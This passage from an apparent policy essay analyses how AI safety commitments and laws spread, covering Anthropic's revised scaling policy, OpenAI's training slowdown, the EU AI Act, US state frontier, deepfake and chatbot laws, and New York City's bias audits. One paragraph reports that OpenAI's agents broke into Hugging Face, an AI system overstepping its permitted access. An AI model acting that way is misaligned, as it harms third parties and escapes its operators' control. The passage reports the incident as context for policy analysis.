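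Anthropic's change went further. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

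Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected the gain from staying out to become a problem, though it acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It replaced the promise with three that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clearly leads | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
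| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such a case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard comes close to putting a catalytic effect in writing. Once a competitor shows that the safeguard works, Anthropic will adopt it if it can do so cheaply. Its promise to delay while in the lead applies when it has the least to lose by delaying, and the promise lapses as rivals catch up.

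The promise to match careful competitors is a conditional commitment with the highest possible threshold, because one careless competitor cancels it. If every developer made only this promise, none would have promised to go first. They could all be careful or all be careless, and neither situation would give anyone a reason to change.

Anthropic retained some promises that do not depend on anyone else. It will maintain its existing safeguards against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, and it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. These measures take staff and computing power. Anthropic made only the open-ended promise to delay conditional, and delay is also the burden that an early mover can do least to reduce for its followers.

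In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and described the addition as mostly a clarification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider" such a pause. A rival can't rely much on a promise to consider pausing.

A retreat may also discourage others from committing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" This is evidence of lost trust among people who follow the company closely, but it doesn't show whether any rival weakened its own policy as a result.

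### Pauses without a promise from rivals

Later in 2026, both companies held back without a guarantee that others would do the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a slowdown after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be critically dangerous as a hacking tool. It paused reinforcement learning, one type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

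OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the slowdown, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the company's critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards for its release.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act, since its systems had caused the incident and might cause another. This supports premise 1, that some actors adopt safety measures for private reasons, more than it supports premise 3. OpenAI does not mention a rival's earlier restraint as a reason for slowing down.

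On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei's essay also proposed legislation to pace the whole industry. Two days later, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so it was holding back models without having promised to do so in that situation.

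Written commitments are therefore unreliable predictors of what companies will do, which may be less or more than they promised. OpenAI once promised its safety team far more computing power than it delivered, while Anthropic paused releases nine months after saying that it could not commit to acting alone. The gain from staying out seems to have deterred Anthropic from making an open-ended promise more than it deterred either company from a particular pause.

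A pause in general release is also a limited restraint. The developer loses sales but can still use the withheld model in its own research, and rivals cannot easily check whether it has slowed down there too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic's rivals can now hold back comparable models or try to win its customers, and their choice will be unusually direct evidence on premise 3.

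## Other reasons why AI rules spread

AI rules also spread for reasons that have little to do with savings. When one government passes an AI law and another soon passes a similar one, the first law may have made the second cheaper, but counting adopters isn't enough to tell whether this or something else explains the spread.

One reason is market pressure. Its best-known form is the Brussels effect, in which the EU's product rules become the norm worldwide. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, this requires, among other things, that producers find it hard to move their business away from the EU and that making a separate version for the EU costs them more than following its rules everywhere. Other governments may then adopt the same rules. Some did so with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to keep data flowing between their countries and Europe.

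Greenleaf warns in *EU AI Act* that people use the term loosely, and distinguishes rules that companies outside the EU must follow by law from those they adopt for other reasons. A Californian firm that documents its hiring software because it sells to French employers is only obeying EU law. If it also did so for customers in Texas, where EU law doesn't require it, the rule would have spread.

Governments may also imitate each other to look modern or responsible. They may respond separately to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT or a serious accident. Or a more powerful actor may coerce them with lawsuits, tariffs or the loss of funding. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern of adoption.

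| Explanation | Who follows | What they adopt | If the early mover retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Those who already found the rule nearly worthwhile | The parts that were expensive to develop | Most stay, because the savings remain |
| Market pressure | Firms and countries that depend on the early mover's market | Whatever satisfies that market | They relax too |
| Reputation | Governments with an audience to impress | A similar structure with weak duties | They lose interest once the rule is out of fashion |
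| Common pressure | Everyone the event affects | Different answers to the same problem | Little changes |
| Coercion | Those who depend on whoever makes the threat | What the threat demands | They leave once the threat ends |

These patterns can overlap. For example, if companies already follow EU rules everywhere, they pay little extra when another country adopts the same rules, so market pressure can itself produce a catalytic effect.

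### The EU AI Act abroad

In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively forecast that parts of the EU's AI Act, then a draft, would have a Brussels effect on both other countries' laws and companies' products, especially those of large American technology firms. The Act became law in 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring.

The forecast has done poorly for laws so far. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists the United States (at the federal level), Britain, China, India and Japan among countries that have preferred rules for particular industries or uses. South Korea, Vietnam and Peru have passed broader laws. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. In late 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill modelled on the EU's approach. Industry had already weakened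 some of its high-risk provisions, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, and the lower house was still reviewing the bill when Park wrote.

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many countries that might have copied the EU's rules have turned to lighter rules or to closer ties with the United States or China, because they find investment more attractive than comprehensive policy.

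There is more evidence of an effect on companies. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the Act in their disclosures, 47% were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based", and finds it strongest where companies have market reasons to comply. Market pressure would explain this pattern well. But a company can cite a law without changing its products, and any company that sells AI systems in Europe has to pay attention to the Act anyway.

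Companies can also limit the effect by treating Europe separately. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American firms responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. This is easy with a consent screen or a feature that can be switched off by country, but harder with a test for dangerous capabilities, because testing a model for European regulators also tests it for everyone else who uses the same model.

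### Why South Korea copied the Act

South Korea is the clearest case of a country copying the EU. Its AI Framework Act took full effect on 22 January 2026, before the EU's own high-risk rules. Park finds that South Korea had no pressing need to harmonise its rules with anyone else's, so market pressure explains little of this.

Park points instead to domestic politics. The science ministry had taken over AI policy through a division descended from the telecommunications regulator, and it wanted a quick law and wider authority. Civic groups wanted EU-style protections. Members of the responsible parliamentary committee wanted to be early movers with the first AI law, although they were copying one from elsewhere.

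The Korean law is much gentler than the EU original. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU gives different duties to companies that develop AI systems and companies that use them, but the Korean law puts both in a single category, "AI business operator". It also mostly protects users, whereas the EU law protects anyone the system affects. If an employer buys an AI system to screen job applicants, the ministry's rules treat the employer as a user in need of protection and give rejected applicants much less protection.

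We would expect a borrowed structure with weak penalties from a government that cares mainly about its reputation, but also from a compromise. Officials have privately suggested that they included regulation to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* notes that both South Korea and Japan avoided the Act's stricter requirements, and treats the extent of the EU's influence as an open question.

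Did the EU's early action save South Korea anything? A ready-made structure presumably shortened the drafting, and Park lists speed among the ministry's motives. But the law still took more than four years, and an earlier set of eleven bills lapsed. The ministry then changed much of the scheme through regulations, and a presidential council has ordered amendments to fix the flaws that remain. Some of what South Korea saved on drafting it is now spending on repairs. (Park is not a neutral observer, having advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and later led the drafting of proposed amendments.)

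Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law* points out that a country that regulates first cannot learn from other countries' experience. South Korea could copy the EU's text, but the EU had not yet enforced its high-risk rules, so nobody knew how well they worked.

Companies also save less when countries copy each other's rules imperfectly. The US International Trade Administration's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* tells American companies to assess their compliance before they launch a product there. A company that has prepared for the EU's rules can reuse some of that work, but it has to check again which duties fall on whom.

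The Korean term "high-impact AI" came from Canada's bill, which expired eleven days after South Korea's parliament passed its own. A draft can therefore help a later adopter even if the country that wrote it never passes it into law.

### The EU's retreat

The EU has since postponed the most demanding part of its law. The Council of the EU announced in *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) that the high-risk rules due on 2 August 2026 would apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. It also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act. The EU published the change on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

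The EU tightened other parts of the law. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. The delay therefore reflects doubts about the high-risk rules more than a general loss of interest in regulating AI.

Park links the retreat to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and to American criticism at the Paris AI summit in 2025. South Korea loosened its rules at about the same time. Its ministry published draft regulations in September 2025, two months before the European Commission proposed the delay, so it can't have been copying that proposal. More likely, both governments worried about falling behind in AI. Shared pressures can lead governments to loosen rules at the same time, as well as to adopt them.

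### From California to New York and Illinois

American state laws have spread faster than the EU Act and resemble each other more closely. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, that summer, so California did not persuade New York to act, but it did influence what the New York law finally required.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the version signed in March 2026 closely tracks California's law. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*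 reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and that the announcement called the law a "unified benchmark" that builds on California's framework.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law, SB 315, follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws but adds an audit requirement.

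| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Other differences | No exemption for universities | Exempts academic research; lets the state's financial regulator write further rules | Stronger internal channels for whistleblowers; bars local AI rules |

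A company that already complied with SB 53 had little more to do to comply with New York's law, so SB 53 did have a catalytic effect. The similarity between the laws probably also weakened opposition. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company sees the state laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

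Market pressure would produce much the same pattern. A leading developer can hardly avoid California, and it would gain little by writing a separate safety framework for the same model in Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard. If so, the next state to copy SB 53 will find it easy partly because the law will change little. Developers will already be publishing their frameworks, and the state will mainly gain the power to enforce the rules itself.

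All three states also have Democratic governors, and all three acted while there was no comparable federal law. Even without California's example, New York would probably have passed an AI law, perhaps a stricter one.

Illinois's audit requirement is harder to explain by lower costs, because no earlier state had required audits. Illinois could have copied the existing laws but added a new burden. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If those states also require audits, Illinois may have made that easier, since the largest developers will already have auditors.

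### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to stop state AI laws from spreading. In 2025 the Trump administration sought a ten-year block on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Park, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for a national framework to override them.

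Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois followed despite the administration's strong opposition. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. The threat of lawsuits raised the expected cost of acting, so these states either did not take the threat very seriously or saw enough political benefit to act anyway.

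Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive order has not done. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September went further, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. It would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

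The drafts suggest that early action can also spread by making the alternative to joining worse. Each new state law gives companies another set of rules to track, so a single federal law becomes more attractive to them even if it costs as much as before. A company can therefore support national regulation without valuing safety more than it did.

A federal law that overrides state laws could also extend some duties to the whole country while removing others. The House draft would extend disclosure of catastrophic risks nationwide, but its ban on state laws might end the annual audits in Illinois. The November midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to persist after the elections but thinks the result could bring a federal standard.

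### Does binding cooperation need a crisis?

State and EU laws do not bind the United States and China to a common rule. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international cooperation on AI may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to accept international limits when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies also far outspend regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry estimates suggest the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026 alone.

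In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) takes a similar view. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These examples show that crises can produce institutions, but not that only crises do. Chesterman also cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone as proof that governments can sometimes act swiftly.

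Case studies from Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that early movers are not wasting their time, even if the crisis thesis is right. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments could work through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which already existed. They coordinated bank rescues quickly and later agreed on stricter capital requirements.

In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which locked computer files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had the expertise to coordinate the national response, and Britain later centralised its handling of such attacks. International rules changed little, because no international body had the authority or a plan to change them.

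COVID-19 was a far larger crisis, with more than 7 million official deaths, yet it led to few lasting arrangements for dealing with similar threats. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and governments disagreed about the facts and blamed one another.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises usually speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. They also describe how an American-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For AI, they recommend writing draft treaties now and giving government safety institutes a formal role in a crisis.

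Suppose joining a binding agreement costs a government 10, and the government values joining at 3. Early movers then write a draft, train inspectors and develop tests, which cuts the cost to 6. The government still refuses, so their work seems to have achieved nothing. If a crisis years later raises the value to 8, the government joins, though it would have refused at a cost of 10. Its decision to join therefore depends on both the crisis and the early movers' work.

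Three cases are too few to show how much existing institutions matter. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the success in 2008 to harm that hit all the major economies, a shared understanding of the causes, and officials with emergency powers. The World Health Organization existed long before COVID-19, so having an institution is not enough. Preparation can also decay before a crisis comes. Chesterman writes that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park led to safety institutes on several continents, but by 2025 the British and American institutes had new names and that year's summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title.

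The idea of a delayed benefit is also hard to test, because before a crisis, a count of adopters doesn't show whose preparation is useful. A better check in the meantime is whether the draft agreements, trained staff and working tests exist.

### Telling the explanations apart

Measured compliance costs would be the most direct evidence. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer could record the hours it spends on each and compare them with the hours it spent on SB 53. A drop might only reflect the developer's own experience, so a company that passes the $500 million revenue threshold later and has to comply for the first time would be a better test. If it spends less than similar companies did in California's first year, the savings have passed from one company to another.

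Market pressure cannot explain why anyone with nothing at stake in the early mover's market would adopt its rules. An example is a developer with no European customers that adopts the EU's high-risk rules. The EU's delay of those rules is a further test of why companies adopt them. Some companies prepared for August 2026, but the rules will now not apply for at least sixteen months after that. If many of these companies drop the measures, they were probably responding to the law. If they keep them, the measures may be worth having, though some companies will keep them only because they expect the rules to arrive eventually.

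We could test whether governments adopt AI rules for reputation by looking at what they spend after the announcement. A government that mainly wanted to be first has little reason to hire investigators three years later. Governments responding to a common pressure should pass laws at about the same time but in different words, so shared wording, and especially shared mistakes, suggests copying. Even then, we would have to ask the drafters whether copying saved them work or just made the law easier to defend.

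Whether developers follow a rule only because they are forced to is easiest to detect when the rule ends. If Congress overrides the Illinois law, developers will be free to cancel their annual audits, and any that keep them will have a reason other than the law.

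## Early action against individual harms

When a government outlaws faked sexual images, most of the benefit is private in Hale's sense, so governments gain little from free-riding. Voters tend to reward politicians who protect children and victims. A state gets few advantages from not acting, since hardly any business would move there to host such images. The work is also easy to reuse, because a legislature can copy another's statute and a company can use the same compliance tools in several states.

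Individual harms should therefore suit early movers well, except where the private benefit is large enough that governments will act without their help. Suppose a law costs a state 3 to write and enforce, and copying an earlier law reduces this to 2. A state that values the protection at 5 would pass the law either way, and a state that values it at 1 would never pass it. The early mover changes the outcome only in states that value the protection between 2 and 3. Under this model, laws against individual harms will spread quickly, but that is weak evidence of a catalytic effect.

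### Faked sexual images

Laws on sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) have spread quickly across American states. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 32 states with such laws in January 2025 and 45 by July. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counts 46 in January 2026. These counts combine laws on images of children with laws on images of adults, and only 18 states had passed both kinds.

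President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, making it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. By then, 31 states already had similar criminal laws, according to MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *Take It Down Act* (2025) reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. With margins this wide, Congress probably didn't need the states to make the decision easier.

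Other states' deepfake laws were only part of the reason that drafting took little work. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* explains that many states extended their existing laws to cover AI-generated images, while Louisiana wrote a separate law. A state that adds a few words to its own "revenge porn" law saves a lot of work, and most of that saving comes from what its own legislators had already written.

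Later states did not find it easy to get images taken down. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that states often struggle to make platforms remove content. The federal act requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The federal government, a late adopter, had the nationwide authority over platforms that dozens of early movers had lacked. Because platforms must now run a removal system, the next government to require one will add less to their work.

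Legislatures that copy a law can also copy its legal weaknesses. WashU Law warns that broad bans on explicit images may conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, and critics of the federal act fear that people will use it to suppress lawful material. But later adopters can learn from court rulings before drafting their own laws, such as the October 2024 decision in which a federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes.

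We can't infer from the number of laws whether fewer people now make or share these images. Bengio and colleagues noted that data are limited, so even a large decline might be hard to detect. Removal times and repeat reports from victims would be better measures of the federal act's effect than the number of states with similar laws.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what any of these laws can achieve. Safeguards on commercial image generators won't stop someone who makes a fake with an open model on a home computer. The police can still prosecute whoever publishes the image if they can identify that person. Platforms can share digital fingerprints of images that victims have reported, which makes further copies easier to block, but this can't catch a new fake until a victim reports it.

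Provenance labels, which are marks or hidden data in a file that record where it came from, including whether an AI system made it, have a similar weakness. A label becomes more useful as more image generators attach it and more platforms display it. But as long as some popular generators attach no label, viewers can learn little from a missing one, and people can run open models without labelling anything. Labels also suit some harms better than others. They could help a voter who wonders whether a politician's speech is real, but a student whose classmates are passing around a faked sexual image is humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake.

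### Chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots are AI systems that simulate an ongoing human relationship. In 2025, California signed SB 243, the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors, which took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026), the law built on earlier efforts in New York and elsewhere. Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026. By June, eleven states had laws that Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) calls "broadly similar".

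There is good evidence that Oregon and Washington copied parts of California's companion chatbot law, SB 243. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that Washington defines a companion chatbot much as California does. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that both new laws follow SB 243 but go further, with rules on chatbot design and on features that keep users talking. However, protecting children is popular in both Republican and Democratic states. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Republican Idaho and Nebraska alongside Democratic Oregon and Washington among the year's first adopters. Many of these states might have acted without California's example, though probably with more varied laws.

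The laws overlap enough for a company to reuse much of its work. All eleven states require operators to remind users that they are talking to AI and to refer them to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often the reminders must appear.

| States | Required reminders |
|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours for all users |
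| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Every three hours for minors only |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors |

A company that reminded every user once an hour would meet the timing rules in all eleven states without knowing anyone's age. It would need only small adjustments to meet the crisis rules in each state. For example, Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders. If a twelfth state copied these rules, a company that already operated in the other eleven would have little more to do to comply.

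The cost of age checks is harder to reduce. Most of the states restrict what chatbots may do with minors, such as having sexual or romantic conversations. Some require operators to verify or estimate users' ages first. Others apply the restrictions when an operator knows or should reasonably believe that a user is a minor, and some apply them to everyone so that nobody has to prove their age. A company can buy age-checking software that others have already tested, but, as with tests for dangerous capabilities, it still has to pay for its own checks. It also has to protect any documents users submit and accept that some users will leave.

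It is too early to know whether these laws protect children, since Oregon's and Washington's don't take effect until January 2027. Comparing states may not settle the question either. If companies apply California's rules to all their American users, children in states without a law will benefit too, and the comparison will show no difference even if the rules work.

### When the supplier is somewhere else

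A government can protect its residents from a company only if it can enforce its laws against that company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The harm was to one identifiable person, but it was unclear which country's courts should hear the case or whose law should apply. The case did not go ahead.

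Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is easier to hold liable than the model's developer, whose responsibility remains unsettled. A patient may therefore have a claim only against a small firm that cannot pay.

Suppliers beyond a country's reach weaken the claim that governments can act alone. If they cause 40% of a harm, even a perfectly enforced national law prevents at most 60% of it. The rest depends on what other governments do, which brings back some of the free-riding problem. The problem is smaller for large markets, because a foreign company loses more if California or the EU shuts it out than if a small country does.

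### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

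The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female ones. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, which here is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

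Few employers published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024), for which 155 students checked 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it gives them wide discretion to decide whether it covers them. For instance, a tool may fall outside the law if the employer gives its score no more weight than some other factor, so two employers using the same software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

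The number of published audits remained low. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, some posted by software vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Auditing became cheaper. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells audits, describe software that automates much of the work and offer their experience to other cities and states. Employers that use the same tool can also pool their data. But a pooled audit may contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it, so it may not show how that employer's applicants fare. Some audits used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which costs very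 little but can't show whether a tool is biased.

Other obstacles did not shrink. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they examined lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and better software cannot recover information that applicants never gave. Publishing a bad result is also legally risky, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. *Null Compliance* cites auditors who said that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing would leave such an employer worse off, however many other employers publish.

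Weak enforcement made New York City's AI hiring law easy to avoid. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the responsible department.

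As a result, we don't know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* suggests that its most likely benefit is to make employers examine their tools and ask whether they need them. The paper cites one employer that said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

### Whether failure teaches

According to MultiState's *Employment & AI*, many state bills at first followed New York City's law in requiring disclosure and audits. Eight months after the city began enforcing its law, Bloomberg Law's *New York State Bills Push AI Worker Bias Guardrails Past NYC Law* (2024) described two bills that would have required broader and more detailed audits than the city's. Worker advocates said the bills would fill the gaps the city had left.

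But the audit requirement did not spread. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) finds that no other jurisdiction has adopted the city's model. Connecticut's 2026 law derives from laws such as Local Law 144, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but it requires employers to notify people and does not require audits. Illinois has also required notices since January 2026, but by June the state had postponed its rules on how to give them.

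New York's experience probably explains little of this retreat. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on algorithmic bias with one that relies mainly on notices. It did so a few weeks before the original was due to take effect, so it could not have learned from how that law worked. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) attributes the wider move away from audits partly to pressure from the technology industry and to White House efforts to override state laws.

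Researchers who studied Local Law 144 recommended a public collection of all audits, a standard format for them, and a definition based on what a tool does rather than how an employer claims to use it. The new laws adopted little of this. Connecticut's law covers any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which looks wider than New York City's definition. Colorado's covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, and a lawyer told Bloomberg Government that some developers might use this wording to escape their obligations.

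Connecticut addressed one problem that had discouraged employers in New York by letting courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. California's civil rights rules also let employers use audits in their defence. An audit can therefore help the employer that pays for it. Neither state makes employers publish the results, though, so outsiders may learn even less than they do in New York.

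Later legislators can thus learn from an early failure, but they won't necessarily draw the same lesson from it. New York's experience can help supporters of strong audits write a better law, but it can also give opponents a reason to drop audits. In the model's terms, failure can lower both the cost of designing a good law and the benefit that legislators expect from it.

The city may still provide a more useful example. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible department now has more money and staff and is watching algorithmic decisions closely. If it starts to penalise employers that skip their audits, other legislatures will see how the law works when enforced.

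## Early action against collective harms

A government can act alone against faked sexual images, but it can't prevent a catastrophe started by a careless developer elsewhere on its own. Collective harms are therefore the hardest test of premise 4, that no gap between thresholds stops the chain before it reaches the actors who matter.

How much one holdout matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. Preventing misuse resembles a weakest-link good, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help, even if nine others refuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem between frontier companies.

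Partial participation helps more with accidents, because each careless developer adds its own risk. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of disastrously losing control of a system if careless and a 0.2% chance if careful, and that the risks are independent. If all ten are careless, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18% a year. It falls to just under 4% if nine are careful, and to 2% if all ten are. Nine careful developers therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in risk, though less if the tenth has the most capable systems.

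The number of developers who could cause the harm also matters. If only three companies can build a sufficiently dangerous model, an agreement among those three is enough until a fourth catches up. If the fourth is eight months behind, the agreement works for eight months at most, but that time may still be valuable. While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, for example, software makers could fix weaknesses before rivals had models able to find them.

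### Knowledge spreads more cheaply than restraint

Safety knowledge can reach even a holdout in a rival country. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, together with tests of 18 models. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls it China's first comprehensive framework of this kind, though Concordia, a Chinese safety organisation, helped write the framework. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, the British government's free toolkit. Britain's early spending therefore saved work for a Chinese laboratory without any agreement between the two governments.

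Developers can also get help writing safety frameworks. METR publishes examples and offers to advise companies. SaferAI, which rates frameworks, helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write one.

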